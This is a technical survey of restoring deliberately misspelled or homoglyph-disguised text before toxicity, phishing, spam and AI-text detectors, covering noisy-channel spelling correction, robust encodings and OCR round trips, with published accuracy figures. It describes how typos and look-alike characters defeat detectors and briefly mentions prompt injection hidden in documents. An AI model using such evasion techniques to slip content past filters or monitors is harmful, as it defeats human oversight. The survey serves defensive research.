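Misspellings such as "dwnbeat" and "beuatiful" remain after Unicode cleaning. To fix them, a spelling corrector flags a suspect word, lists the words the writer may have meant, ranks them, and substitutes the top candidate. Sometimes the altered string fits several words about equally well, and even a very good corrector has to guess.

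*A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model* (Kernighan, Church and Gale, 1990) described a program called *correct* that worked this way on newspaper text. An existing spell checker flagged the words it did not recognise. *Correct* then searched a word list for entries one edit away from each flagged string, where an edit was a missing letter, an extra letter, a wrong letter or a swap of two adjacent letters.

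A spell-checker flagged 14,742 words in seven months of Associated Press newswire. About 47% had exactly one candidate correction, so there was nothing to rank, 26% had two or more, and 27% had none. For example, "admininistration" has two extra letters, and "notcampaigning" lacks a space, which a corrector cannot add if it picks from a list of single words.

### The noisy-channel rule

To rank the candidates, *correct* treated the writer's word as a signal that had passed through a noisy channel, such as a crackling telephone line, and come out as the observed string w. It picked the candidate c that maximises

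P(c) × P(w|c)

P(c) is the probability that a writer uses the word c, which the program estimated from how common the word is. P(w|c) is the probability that a writer who meant c would type w.

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of each candidate after seeing the typo:

P(c|w) = P(c) × P(w|c) / P(w)

P(w) is the same for every candidate, so leaving it out does not change the ranking.

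A corrector needs to consider both how common a word is and how likely the typing error is. *How to Write a Spelling Corrector* (Norvig, 2007) gives the example of "thew". "Thaw" seems a good candidate because the typist would only have had to hit one wrong vowel. "The" would require typing an extra letter at the end, which seems less likely, but it is one of the most common words in English.

Kernighan and colleagues estimated P(c) by counting words in 44 million words of newswire. They added 0.5 to each count so that a word absent from the sample would not get a probability of zero. P(w|c) depends on how often writers make each slip, and they had no list of those frequencies. They began by assuming that all slips were equally likely, ran the program over the newswire, counted the slips that its corrections implied, and repeated the process with the new counts. In the resulting tables, writers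 had typed "e" for "a" 388 times and had never typed "b" for "a".

These counts measure accidental errors. Someone who alters a word to get past a filter has no reason to choose a common mistake, so the rule may score the true word too low.

### The example of "acress"

Kernighan and colleagues chose the typo "acress" as an unusually hard case. It is one edit away from six words. The table gives their published figures, with P(w|c) converted to slips per million opportunities.

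| Candidate | Slip that produces "acress" | Count in the newswire | P(w|c), per million | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acres | extra "s" (two possible places) | 2,879 | 32 and 34 | 45% |
| actress | missing "t" | 1,343 | 117 | 37% |
| across | "e" for "o" | 8,436 | 9.3 | 18% |
| access | "r" for "c" | 2,280 | 0.2 | 0% |
| caress | "ca" swapped to "ac" | 4 | 1.6 | 0% |
| cress | extra "a" | 0 | 1.4 | 0% |

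Each candidate's final probability is its count multiplied by P(w|c), divided by the total for all candidates. "Actress" scores 0.157, "across" 0.077 and "acres" 0.190 over its two routes. The other three candidates add almost nothing to the total, so "actress" gets 0.157 / 0.424, or 37%. "Across" is six times as common as "actress" but scores lower because writers are far more likely to drop a "t" after a "c" than to type "e" for "o".

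The program therefore returned "acres", which was probably wrong. The newswire had described someone as a "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour" had defined her.

Using a different sample of English can change which word the program picks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, kept the slip probabilities but took the word counts from a newer collection of 404 million words. Their scores work out at 37% for "across", 35% for "actress" and 28% for "acres". The program would now return "across", which is also wrong, even though the other two words together have a 63% probability.

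Jurafsky and Martin used the neighbouring words to choose between the candidates. They replaced each candidate's plain word frequency with the probability that it follows "versatile" and the probability that "whose" follows it. "Versatile" did not separate "actress" from "across", since each follows it with a probability of 0.000021. But "whose" follows "actress" with a probability of 0.0010 and "across" with a probability of 0.000006. Multiplying these figures by the slip probabilities makes "actress" about 2,000 times as likely as "across".

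### When even the best guess is unreliable

Context does not always help so much. Suppose somebody writes "She put the bok on the shelf." The writer may have left out a letter of "book" or mistyped the last letter of "box", and both words fit the sentence. If a corrector gives "book" a probability of 70% and "box" 30% (invented figures), choosing "book" every time is the best policy, and it still fails in three out of ten such sentences. In general,

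chance of a wrong correction = 1 − P(best candidate | w and the context)

This remainder is the residual ambiguity. A better model can reduce it by using evidence that a weaker one missed, such as a mention of a lid in the next sentence. If the text contains no such evidence, a better model can only estimate the odds more accurately.

People cannot always tell which word was meant either. Kernighan and colleagues gave three judges 564 flagged words, each with two candidate corrections and a few lines of surrounding text. The judges said they were not sure in 13% to 22% of cases, and in roughly another 20% they decided that the flagged word was correct.

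The program's best-known result excludes these cases. It covers the 329 words for which at least two judges agreed on one of the candidates, and *correct* picked the same candidate for 87% of them. The figure fell to 80% without P(c) and to 75% without P(w|c). Always taking the first candidate in alphabetical order gave 52%. Individual judges scored 96% to 99%, but they had the surrounding lines and the program did not. The 87% therefore measures how well the program ranks two candidates when people can tell which is right. Ordinary text also contains the cases that the test excluded.

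The program's probabilities were fairly reliable, however. When it assigned its choice a probability of about 80%, the judges agreed with that choice roughly 80% of the time. An operator can therefore leave a word unchanged when no candidate is likely enough. A toxicity filter could instead check whether any plausible candidate is a slur.

### How the candidates multiply

A word of n letters has n possible deletions, n − 1 swaps of adjacent letters, 26n replacements and 26(n + 1) insertions. The total is 54n + 25, which for the eight-letter word "compound" is 8 + 7 + 208 + 234 = 457 strings.

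Some of these are duplicates. Adding a second "m" to "compound" gives the same string whether it goes before or after the existing one. Norvig's program generated 442 distinct strings from "somthing", which also has eight letters. Only two of them, "something" and "soothing", were in its dictionary of about 32,000 words.

Each of the 457 strings has about 457 variants of its own, so two edits produce roughly 209,000 strings. Fewer of them are distinct, because the same two edits can usually be made in either order. For the nine letters of "something", the same calculation gives about 261,000, but Norvig counted 90,902 distinct strings. Eight words in his dictionary were within two edits of "somthing", including "nothing", "loathing" and "sorting".

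Most accidental misspellings involve a single edit, so many correctors consider only words one edit away. Norvig's program also considered words two edits away, but only if it found no known word within one. It therefore changed "adres" to "acres", one edit away, when the writer had meant "address", which is two. Leaving out a doubled letter is a common slip and typing "d" for "c" is a rare one, but the program had no estimate of P(w|c), the probability of typing w when c was meant. It corrected 75% of 270 misspellings in one test set and 68% of 400 in another. In the second set, 23 of the intended words were more than two edits away.

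Raising the limit on edits causes the most trouble for short words, because a short string is much more likely to be a few edits away from other words. Two edits can replace nearly half the letters in a five-letter word. In the examples of Kernighan and colleagues, "absorbant" had one candidate within a single edit, while "spash" had nine, including "splash", "smash", "slash" and "stash".

### Errors that are words themselves

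A dictionary check cannot flag "form" where the writer meant "from", because both are words. Jurafsky and Martin, citing a 1992 survey by Kukich, estimate that such real-word errors make up 25% to 40% of spelling errors. Their examples include "fifteen minuets" and "can they lave him my messages". The estimate covers only accidental errors. Spell checkers now catch many other mistakes as people type, so real-word errors may make up a larger share of those left in today's text.

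Random edits probably produce a smaller share of real words, at least when the original word is long. Of the 90,902 strings within two edits of "something", only three besides "something" itself were in Norvig's dictionary. Edits to short words are more likely to produce other real words. An inserted space can also go undetected, as in "mort gage", because a large dictionary accepts both halves.

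To catch a real-word error, a corrector has to treat every word as a suspect. Jurafsky and Martin work through the phrase "two of thew". "Thew" is a rare word for muscular strength, so the writer may have meant it. They assume that writers type 95% of words correctly, which gives these scores:

- "the": 0.000007 (probability of the slip) × 0.48 (probability of "the" after "two of") = 333 × 10⁻⁸
- "thew": 0.95 (probability of typing it correctly) × 0.0000000995 (probability of "thew" after "two of") = 9.45 × 10⁻⁸

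"The" scores about 35 times as high as "thew", but this result depends on the assumed error rate. If the writer gets only one word in 1,000 wrong instead of one in 20, and every slip is 50 times rarer, "the" scores 6.7 and "thew" 9.9, so the corrector leaves the phrase unchanged.

When a spelling corrector runs before a detector, the operator does not know in advance whether the text will be altered, with perhaps an error in every fifth word, or carefully edited, with almost none. A setting that suits altered text will change more of the correct words in edited text.

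### Why names, slang and rare words fail most

A corrector can return only words on its list. Norvig's dictionary did not contain "auxiliary", so his program changed "auxillary" to "axillary", which means "of the armpit". The dictionary lacked the intended word for 5% of the misspellings in his first test set and 11% in the second.

Names are a worse problem, because no list contains them all. A program without "Browne" on its list will probably change a correct "Browne" to "Brown". Even if the list contains the name, it is rare, so P(c) is small and a common word with a similar spelling can outrank it. Jurafsky and Martin describe this overcorrection of names and other rare words as a known weakness of the basic method.

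A longer word list helps only partly. According to Jurafsky and Martin, one study found that a 100,000-word dictionary covered only 73% of the different words in a collection of web searches. The dictionary lacked "pics", "xbox" and "mallorca". Google's researchers instead used the ten million most frequent strings from a large sample of web pages. Such a list inevitably contains misspellings, so the program needs a better way to recognise them.

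A misspelling can go undetected when it matches a rare word on the corrector's list. Norvig's program left "wonted" and "planed" unchanged where the writers had meant "wanted" and "planned". Early researchers recommended small dictionaries for this reason, though a 1989 study that Jurafsky and Martin cite found larger ones more useful in practice.

Slang raises a different problem, because the writer chose the spelling. Sperduti and Moreo distinguish spelling correction, for accidental typos, from text normalisation, which turns slang and other deliberate variants into standard forms. Some people stretch "wow" over a dozen letters to show surprise. A corrector limited to two edits cannot restore the standard spelling, and doing so might remove emphasis that would help a toxicity filter. A more serious error occurs if a slang insult is missing from the corrector's word list and the corrector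 replaces it with a harmless word of similar spelling.

More cautious programs protect certain strings, such as numbers and single letters, from any change. They also require a candidate to beat the original by a clear margin:

log P(c|w) − log P(w|w) > θ

Here P(w|w) is the probability that the writer meant the word as written. A higher θ protects more names and slang but leaves more misspellings uncorrected.

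### What context models add

Early context models counted short sequences of words in a sample of text, but most sequences never occur in the sample, even when they are good English. Church and Gale (1991), in *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, compared several ways of estimating the probability of an unseen context and found some of them useless. One method improved their corrector significantly, and they concluded that context helps only if the program estimates its probabilities very carefully.

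Neural networks can generalise from similar contexts and use clues that are further away. Some correctors use a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and carries forward information from earlier words. Pruthi and colleagues built a word recogniser of this kind to protect classifiers. Other correctors use BERT, a language model that takes in the words on both sides of each word. NeuSpell, a toolkit of neural correctors, treats correction as a labelling task in which the network assigns a corrected word to each input word.

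An operator can ask a large language model to restore altered text without first training it for the task. The model has to find a word that closely resembles the altered string and fits the context. *Close or Cloze?* (Moffett and Dhingra, 2025) sets out to separate these two abilities. The "cloze" in the title refers to tests in which language students fill gaps in a text from context. A model that is good only at filling gaps may return a sensible word that the writer did not use.

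### Which words stay out of reach

Moffett and Dhingra first asked people and programs to restore altered words without any context. They altered 7,911 English words in nine ways, which produced 325,724 strings. Some alterations were phonetic, respelling a word so that it sounds the same. Others were typos, which add, delete, replace or rearrange letters, or visual changes, which use homoglyphs (characters that look alike).

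Five people each restored 500 strings. The table compares their accuracy with that of GNU Aspell, a widely used spelling corrector, and three language models from the study. The language models in the third and fourth rows were given no worked examples. ByT5, a small model that processes bytes instead of tokens, was trained further on altered words.

| | Phonetic | Typo | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|
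| People | 72.3% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| GNU Aspell | 65.8% | 47.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 (2023 version) | 69.4% | 66.2% | 74.5% |
| Llama-2 70B | 56.6% | 54.7% | 40.3% |
| ByT5, trained on the same kind of alteration | 65.9% | 45.4% | 78.9% |
| ByT5, trained on the other two kinds | 46.1% | 31.2% | 22.3% |

Aspell did best on phonetic alterations because it compares how words sound as well as how they are spelled. Scores in the visual column would probably improve if Unicode cleaning came first. Moffett and Dhingra note that GPT-4's high score there may be partly due to cleaning that its operator does behind the scenes.

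A corrector trained on a narrow set of alterations can fail on others. ByT5 beat GPT-4 on visual alterations when it had been trained on them, but got only 22% right when it had been trained on the other kinds. A high score on a kind of alteration seen in training is therefore a poor guide to how a corrector will handle a new one.

GPT-4 exceeded the human scores on two of the three kinds, so those scores are not an upper limit. Some of the human errors were also probably misspelled answers, since the participants had to type each word. GPT-4 still missed about a third of the typos, and the study does not separate words that were too hard for the model from words that nobody could have identified from the string.

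Short words were the hardest for every model. The more accurate a model was, the shorter the words it still missed, with a correlation of −0.87 across ten models. This fits the earlier counts, because a short word has more neighbours and each edit removes a larger share of its letters. The problem may be worse in ordinary text, since the study drew mainly on common words and left out most words with fewer than four letters.

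In a second experiment, Moffett and Dhingra tested the effect of context. They altered one word in each of 5,000 abstracts of scientific papers and asked three smaller models to restore it, first from the altered word alone and then from the whole abstract. With context, each model recovered between 34.5% and 52.9% of the words it had missed without it. But context also made each model miss between 7% and 18% of the words it had restored correctly from the altered word alone.

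Context clearly helped overall. Llama-2 13B, the best of the three, restored 73% of typos with context, up from 53% without it, and the gains on the other two kinds of alteration were similar. About a quarter of the altered words were still wrong, even with a whole abstract as context.

These models date from 2023, and today's would very likely do better. But the test was easy in one respect, because every other word in the abstract was intact. In a text with many altered words, the corrector has to infer each original word from surrounding words that may also be altered.

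## Check whether spelling correction brings detection back

The share of words a spelling corrector restores poorly predicts how well it protects a detector, so an experimenter has to run the detector on the corrected text and compare its accuracy with its accuracy before the attack.

Pruthi and colleagues ran this check in 2019, before large language models were in common use. Their spelling correctors are now out of date, but the study is still useful because they tested several under the same attack and worked out why some protected a classifier better than others.

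### One edit against a film-review classifier

The classifiers labelled film reviews as positive or negative. An attack program tried every allowed edit to a review, one at a time, until the label changed. It could swap two inner letters, delete one, insert one, or replace one with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard. For attacks with two edits, it kept the most damaging first edit and then searched the other words for a second. A review counted as correct only if no edit in the search changed its label, so random typos would do less harm than the figures below suggest. Human readers judged that 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews had kept their sentiment.

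The off-the-shelf corrector in the study was After the Deadline, an open-source program that uses context. Pruthi and colleagues also built their own word recogniser, a recurrent network that receives each word as a first letter, a last letter and an unordered collection of inner letters, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" give it the same input. They misspelled film reviews at random and trained the network to return the original words.

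The recogniser had a vocabulary of 10,000 words and labelled everything else "unknown". The table shows its best version, which replaced each unknown word with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews. The classifier is built on BERT.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Further training on random misspellings | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
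| Further training on misspellings that fooled the classifier | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Best word recogniser | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The spell checker After the Deadline recovered about half of the accuracy lost to a single edit, and the recogniser recovered about two thirds. Training the classifier on misspelled reviews barely helped, because the benefit did not extend to misspellings of other words.

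Correction did not help every classifier. When the attacker made one edit, the spell-checker After the Deadline lowered the accuracy of a classifier that reads whole words from 58.6% to 55.8%, and that of a classifier that reads both words and characters from 56.6% to 48.5%. It undid many swaps, raising the word-level classifier's accuracy from 64.3% to 76.2% when swaps were the only edits allowed. When the attacker could only insert letters, correction lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 55.6%.

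A wrong correction can probably do more harm than none. Suppose a review calls a film "bold" and an extra letter turns the word into "boald". A word-level classifier treats "boald" as unknown and relies on the rest of the review. If a spelling corrector changes it to "bald", the classifier gets a real word that may count against the film.

### Why the most accurate recogniser was not the safest

Pruthi and colleagues tried two other ways of handling unknown words. One passed them on as written. The other sent them to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, trained on a larger collection of film reviews. With this second recogniser, the system restored words most accurately, but it did not give the best protection.

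They explained the difference by what they called sensitivity, the number of different outputs an attacker can induce:

sensitivity = different inputs that reach the classifier / edits tried

Sensitivity is the number of different inputs the classifier can receive divided by the number of misspellings tried, averaged over many sentences. Suppose an attacker tries 100 misspellings of one word and the recogniser restores 80 of them. If it leaves the other 20 unchanged, the classifier can receive 21 different inputs, a sensitivity of 21%. If it replaces all 20 with "a", the classifier can receive only two, a sensitivity of 2%. The recogniser is equally accurate in both cases, but in the first the attacker has many more chances to find an input that changes the label.

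The next table compares the three versions when all four kinds of edit were allowed. To measure the word error rate, Pruthi and colleagues misspelled every word of four or more letters, except very common ones such as "with".

| Unknown words | Words wrong | Sensitivity with BERT | BERT accuracy, one edit | Sensitivity with word-level classifier | Word-level accuracy, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
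| Passed on as written | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% | 63.2% |
| Sent to a second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% | 13.1% | 59.6% |
| Replaced with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% | 11.3% | 63.2% |

In the word-level results, which are the clearest, the second recogniser cut word errors by about a third, yet accuracy under attack was 3.6 percentage points lower than with the other two versions. Passing on an unknown word has the same effect as using a neutral word here, because the classifier treats all unknown words alike. The second recogniser replaces some unknown words with wrong but familiar ones, each of which is a distinct input to the classifier.

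Even a low word error rate can leave mistakes in most reviews. If the recogniser gets 6.9% of words wrong and the errors are independent, it restores a 20-word review perfectly only 24% of the time (0.931 to the power of 20). Most errors will not change the label, but an attacker can search for one that does.

Replacing unknown words with "a" also discards information. In a second task, where a BERT classifier judged whether two sentences meant the same thing, this replacement lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0% because the recogniser replaced correctly spelled names. Two sentences about different people may look like paraphrases once both names are gone. Passing unknown words on as written did not lower accuracy on unaltered text, and after one edit it gave 84.5%, against 82.5% with "a". This test used only 200 examples, so the difference after one edit is four examples.

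### Edits outside the corrector's training

The recogniser's training covered the same four kinds of edit that the attacker used. In *BERT-Defense*, Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) tested it on a wider range of edits. They also tested Pyspellchecker, a standard corrector that uses edit distance and word frequency. They altered 400 sentences and measured how well each program restored them. Higher scores in the table mean the restored sentence is closer in meaning to the original.

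| Edit | Pyspellchecker | 2019 recogniser | BERT-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Shuffled inner letters | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Visual changes | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Phonetic respellings | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Changed word boundaries | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

Of the five kinds of edit in the table, the recogniser beat Pyspellchecker only on shuffled letters, because it is designed to ignore their order. It returns one word for each string it receives, so it cannot split "runningin" into "running in". Sentences with changed word boundaries were still an average of 6.2 character edits away from the originals after the recogniser processed them, compared with 4.5 for Pyspellchecker and 2.0 for BERT-Defense.

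BERT-Defense does not need training on particular edits. It first divides the text into words in several ways and uses edit distance to give each possible word a probability. It then hides one word at a time, uses BERT to estimate how likely each possible word is to fit the gap, and multiplies this probability by the one from edit distance. Each round improves the context for the next. Finally, it uses another language model, GPT, to help choose between the word divisions.

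Many of the visual changes added accents or used unusual characters, so Unicode cleaning would probably raise the scores in that row. It would not help with phonetic respellings or missing spaces.

Keller and colleagues evaluated the restored sentences but did not run a detector. This omission matters most when BERT-Defense fails, because it tends to return a fluent sentence with a different meaning. In one heavily altered example, a phrase about China giving US regulators access became "haine gave us regulators space". Such a sentence might pass a statistical test but could lack the evidence that a phishing filter needs. BERT-Defense also took 8 seconds per sentence on a desktop computer, compared with 0.1 seconds for the 2019 recogniser.

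### Give similar words the same code

If correctors often choose the wrong word, a designer can build a system that doesn't have to choose. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) groups words that share possible typos and gives each group one code. For example, a typo can turn either "at" or "abet" into "aet". If the two words share a code, the classifier receives the same input whichever one the writer meant.

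The study used this approach because its attacker could put one typo in every word, which gives the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 possible versions. The study placed the best 2019 recogniser in front of BERT and tested the combination on six language tasks, including film reviews and paraphrases.

| System | Average accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
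| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with 2019 recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with shared codes | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The figures for the first two systems come from a search that tried only a small fraction of the possible edits, so their true worst-case accuracy is probably lower. The 71.3% is the exact worst-case accuracy. Millions of misspellings of a sentence often produce only a handful of different codes, so a program can check them all. For 66% of the film reviews, every permitted misspelling produced the same sequence of codes.

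The grouping has to balance two aims. If all words shared one code, no typo could have any effect, but the classifier could not tell one sentence from another. If each word had its own code, the classifier would keep all the information but many typos would change its input. Jones and colleagues therefore chose groups using a weighted score:

score = γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

Stability falls when typos of the same word can produce several codes, especially if the word is common. Fidelity falls when words share a code. Under Jones and colleagues' definition, merging two words with frequencies a and b reduces fidelity by 2ab/(a + b). If each word makes up 1% of a text, the loss is 0.01. If one makes up 1% and the other 0.01%, the loss is about 0.0002. The method therefore tends to merge rare words with others and keep common words apart. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3.

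The codes reduced average accuracy on unaltered text by 10.1 percentage points, only 2.1 more than the 2019 recogniser did. However, a classifier has to be trained on coded text before it can use them, and they do not restore the original wording, so they are unsuitable for a watermark test. They could also hide toxicity, because "hate" and "have" share possible typos and a grouping that maximised stability would give them the same code.

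### Tests since 2025

Few published studies test spelling correction in front of current detectors, and such tests are especially hard to find for AI-written text. When Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that a few typos could defeat statistical detectors, they named grammar correction as a possible defence but left it to future work. They tried a simpler remedy for DetectGPT, ignoring each text's least probable tokens. Typos had lowered one version's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.27, and ignoring those tokens raised it to 0.60.

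More recent work on AI-text detection also tends to look for evidence that survives typos. Cui and colleagues added a trained component to Binoculars, and the combination caught about 10 percentage points more of the misspelled texts than Binoculars with Unicode cleaning alone. *IdeaLens* (2026) describes a detector that extracts an outline of a text's ideas before judging it. The extraction removes homoglyphs and zero-width characters, so they do not affect the results. Neither result shows how much a spelling corrector would help. Correcting grammar could even cause new detection errors, since Shill and Nandi list it among the slight alterations that often make detectors fail.

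The best recent evidence comes from spam. *ReCAST* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested restoration on 1,000 real Chinese text messages, which people had labelled as fraud, gambling, pornography or harmless. Senders had disguised most of the harmful messages with edits such as swapping in characters that sound or look alike and adding spaces or symbols. Every system in the table except the last used Qwen3.5-9B, a medium-sized language model, further trained on the task.

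| System | Labels correct | Harmful messages caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 75.8% | 79.2% | 0.67 s |
| Classifier with 20,000 more disguised training messages | 80.6% | 85.1% | 0.68 s |
| Restore the text, then classify it | 83.4% | 86.2% | 1.42 s |
| Classifier that learned restoration in training (ReCAST) | 86.6% | 89.5% | 0.71 s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, without restoration | 92.2% | 94.1% | not reported |

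Restoration clearly helped, but it roughly doubled the time per message. Training the classifier on more disguised examples gave most of the same gain in harmful messages caught. This contrasts with the 2019 result, perhaps because the training examples covered the senders' methods more fully or because the newer model generalises better. Restoration did not increase false alarms. The two-step system and ReCAST shared the lowest false positive rate of the Qwen systems, at 2.8%.

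ReCAST first learns to mark the disguised parts of a message, name the type of disguise and write out the restored text. It then learns to label the message directly. After the first stage, its restored text differed from the correct text by about 3.5% of characters, and it labelled 82.9% of messages correctly. After the second stage, the difference rose slightly to 4.9%, but it labelled 86.4% correctly in the same run. The second stage trained it mainly for labelling, which partly explains this result. Still, the result supports the 2019 finding that better restoration does not guarantee better detection.

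The larger model did best on the original messages, but Huang and colleagues consider it too expensive to run on every message. An operator with fewer messages to check might do better with a stronger detector than with a weak one and a repair step.

Toxicity researchers have more often measured disguise and restoration separately than together. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025), a study of disguised toxic words in Chinese, notes that other recent work on Chinese toxicity does not restore such words. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports that disguises lowered one classifier's score from 79.3 to 56.8. In its restoration tests, a specially trained language model almost always returned fluent Korean, and disguised characters remained in only 1% of outputs, but the model invented content when the original could not be recovered. The easiest disguises to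 undo kept the original letters and only added characters or changed the spacing.

Errors are hard to catch when the corrected text is fluent. An operator who finds a leftover symbol knows that the repair failed, but an invented sentence looks like a successful repair.

Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) tested spelling correction for phishing detection in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*. They combined a corrector called Autocorrect with a program that splits joined words, after rejecting Pyspellchecker because it relied too heavily on word frequency and made unnecessary changes. They trained 15 classifiers with and without this correction step and compared them on later emails that nobody had altered for the test.

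With correction, F1 rose for nine of the 15 classifiers and fell for six, which does not support Kulal and colleagues' statement that the classifiers with correction "consistently outperformed" the others. The best classifier without correction scored 86.6%, and the best with correction scored 84.4%. All five classifiers that used simple word counts improved, perhaps because correction combined several spellings of a word into one count. Four of the five that used Word2Vec, which represents words by the contexts they occur in, got worse, one by only 0.01 points. Correction may also have removed useful evidence, since misspellings have long been a sign of phishing.

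Dictionary correction also leaves many words wrong. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), a program replaced each suspect word with the most common dictionary word within two edits, and recovered the original for 67% of the altered words. The paper tested how typos affect language models' reasoning, so it does not show how a detector would handle the remaining third.

### Conditions under which correction worked

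Correction worked best when the corrector's design or training covered the edits people made to the text. When an attacker could only swap inner letters, the best 2019 recogniser brought BERT back to 88.3%, the same accuracy it had with the recogniser and no attack. When the attacker inserted letters, BERT reached only 78.0%. The restoration model for text messages was also trained on examples of the disguises senders used.

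The number of altered words mattered just as much. On film reviews, the 2019 recogniser gave 75.0% accuracy after one edit and 68.0% after two. When Jones and colleagues allowed a typo in every word, accuracy fell to 53.2%. They trained their own BERT classifier, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large decline.

A vocabulary drawn from similar text also helped. Pruthi and colleagues got 8.7% of words wrong when they used only the recogniser with the larger vocabulary, and 6.9% when they first used the one with the smaller vocabulary, which they had trained on reviews from the same collection as the test. An operator who checks customer emails should therefore train or configure the corrector on customer emails, including the names of products and people.

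The clear successes all involved classifiers that judge what a text means, so a wrong word mattered only if it changed the label. They do not show that correction would make a watermark test or a statistical test of AI authorship work again. The senders of the text messages also had no chance to test their disguises against the restoration model, as an adaptive attacker would.

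## Read the text back from an image: the OCR round trip and its errors

A confusables table can replace only the look-alike characters listed in it, but the OCR round trip doesn't need a list. If a Cyrillic "а" looks exactly like a Latin "a", both produce the same image, so OCR reads them as the same letter.

*When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) expresses the idea as a rule that identical-looking texts should have the same effect on a model. Ordinary detectors break this rule because one visible word can have many encodings. Every letter of "cope" has a Cyrillic look-alike, so a writer can store the word in 2⁴ = 16 ways without changing its appearance, before adding any invisible characters. The OCR round trip should turn all 16 into the same text.

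### What the image leaves out

Zero-width characters normally leave no mark on the image, so the round trip removes them. It also handles invisible characters that make a screen show letters in a different order from the stored one, because the image shows the letters in the order a reader sees. If a cleaning step deletes these characters without rearranging the letters, the detector receives the stored order, which may be nonsense. An operator who uses both steps should therefore convert the text to an image before deleting the characters, or have the cleaning program rearrange the letters first.

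OCR also helps with words written entirely in look-alike letters, such as the Cyrillic "сор" in place of the English "cop". An OCR program set to English will probably return "cop", but it will do the same to the real Russian word, so the language setting matters.

An accurate OCR program keeps visible misspellings such as "dwnbeat" and "mort gage", which still need a spelling corrector.

### From text to image and back

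The operator first chooses a font. Ideally, the font draws Latin and Cyrillic "a" identically, draws "l", "1" and "I" differently, and includes every character that might appear. A font that meets all three requirements is hard to find. When a font lacks a character, rendering software often takes it from another font, and the substitute may look slightly different from the characters around it.

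Type size also affects how accurately a model reads text from an image. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) drew text as images to protect language models from prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the model in a document. They found that models were less likely to obey such instructions in an image. For pages of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, they chose 16-point type, because GPT-5.4 mini read 12-point type much less accurately and 20-point type spread the text over too many pages.

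The rendering program then draws the text, usually in black on white, and starts a new line when the current one is full. Zhang and colleagues' basic version broke lines after about 65 characters. They first put each document in a single image, but one provider rejected images more than 8,000 pixels tall (about 260 lines), and shrinking a tall image could make the letters unreadable. On a set of tasks with long documents, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 90% of them from plain text, 14% from single tall images and 99% from documents split into pages.

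Next, the OCR program finds the lines of text and reads them. Early programs cut a line into separate characters and identified each one. According to *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018), modern ones process a whole line at a time and produce a sequence of labels. This lets them use a letter's neighbours to help identify it.

Most recognisers also take into account which strings are likely in the language, either from a dictionary or from patterns that they learned in training. This is called a language prior. In simplified form, the recogniser picks the string c that maximises

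P(c) × P(image | c)

This is the noisy-channel rule of spelling correction, with an image in place of the typed word. Suppose a blurred word looks equally like "modern" and "modem", and "modern" is 20 times as common in similar texts (an invented figure). The recogniser then gives "modern" a probability of 20/21, or about 95%.

Finally, the program has to restore the original spaces and line breaks. Drawing the text adds a break at the end of every line, and the program should remove these while keeping the writer's own breaks. The simplest way is to draw each paragraph separately or keep a record of the original breaks. Repeated spaces are harder to recover because they appear only as a wider gap. The basic renderer in *Render Before Reading* also dropped the indentation of long lines when it wrapped them. For code, where indentation can change the meaning, Zhang and colleagues wrote a second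 renderer that used a fixed-width font, kept the indentation and numbered the lines.

### Why OCR misreads clean and altered text

Some characters have nearly the same shape. In small type, "rn" can look like "m", and in many fonts "l" is hard to tell from "1" or "I", and "O" from "0". The rest of the word usually shows which character is meant, since "he1lo" is unlikely. In a product code or password, the surrounding text may not help. When GPT-5.4 mini copied a page of computer code for Zhang and colleagues, it turned the variable name "eclf2" into "ec1f2".

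Look-alikes with a visible mark cause a different kind of error. A reader ignores the small hook on "ą" and sees an "a", but a recogniser may take the whole shape for a "q". In *When Vision Fails*, TrOCR, a neural OCR program from Microsoft, copied short English sentences almost perfectly. When Boucher and colleagues added accents to the letters, TrOCR neither dropped them nor reliably recognised them as accents. How attackers can exploit this is covered in the next section.

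If no available font has a shape for a character, the renderer may draw an empty box, which the OCR program can read as a letter, a digit or nothing. Characters that are supposed to be invisible can cause similar errors. *BitAbuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found control characters, originally meant as commands to a machine, in a collection of scam emails. Some systems display these characters as symbols, and on such a system the round trip would add a visible error.

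Spacing errors arise because an image contains gaps of various widths but no space characters. The OCR program may join two words if the gap between them is narrow, or split a word if one of its letters stands a little apart. One such error can change several tokens.

A strong language prior can also replace an unusual string with a familiar one. Suppose an image fits the typo "beuatiful" 1,000 times better than "beautiful", but the recogniser treats "beautiful" as a million times more likely to occur. It will return "beautiful". This unplanned spelling correction may help a toxicity filter, but it can also change a rare surname into a common one. The operator can't tell from the output whether the program read a word or guessed it.

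### *Bad Characters*: a retrofit for existing models

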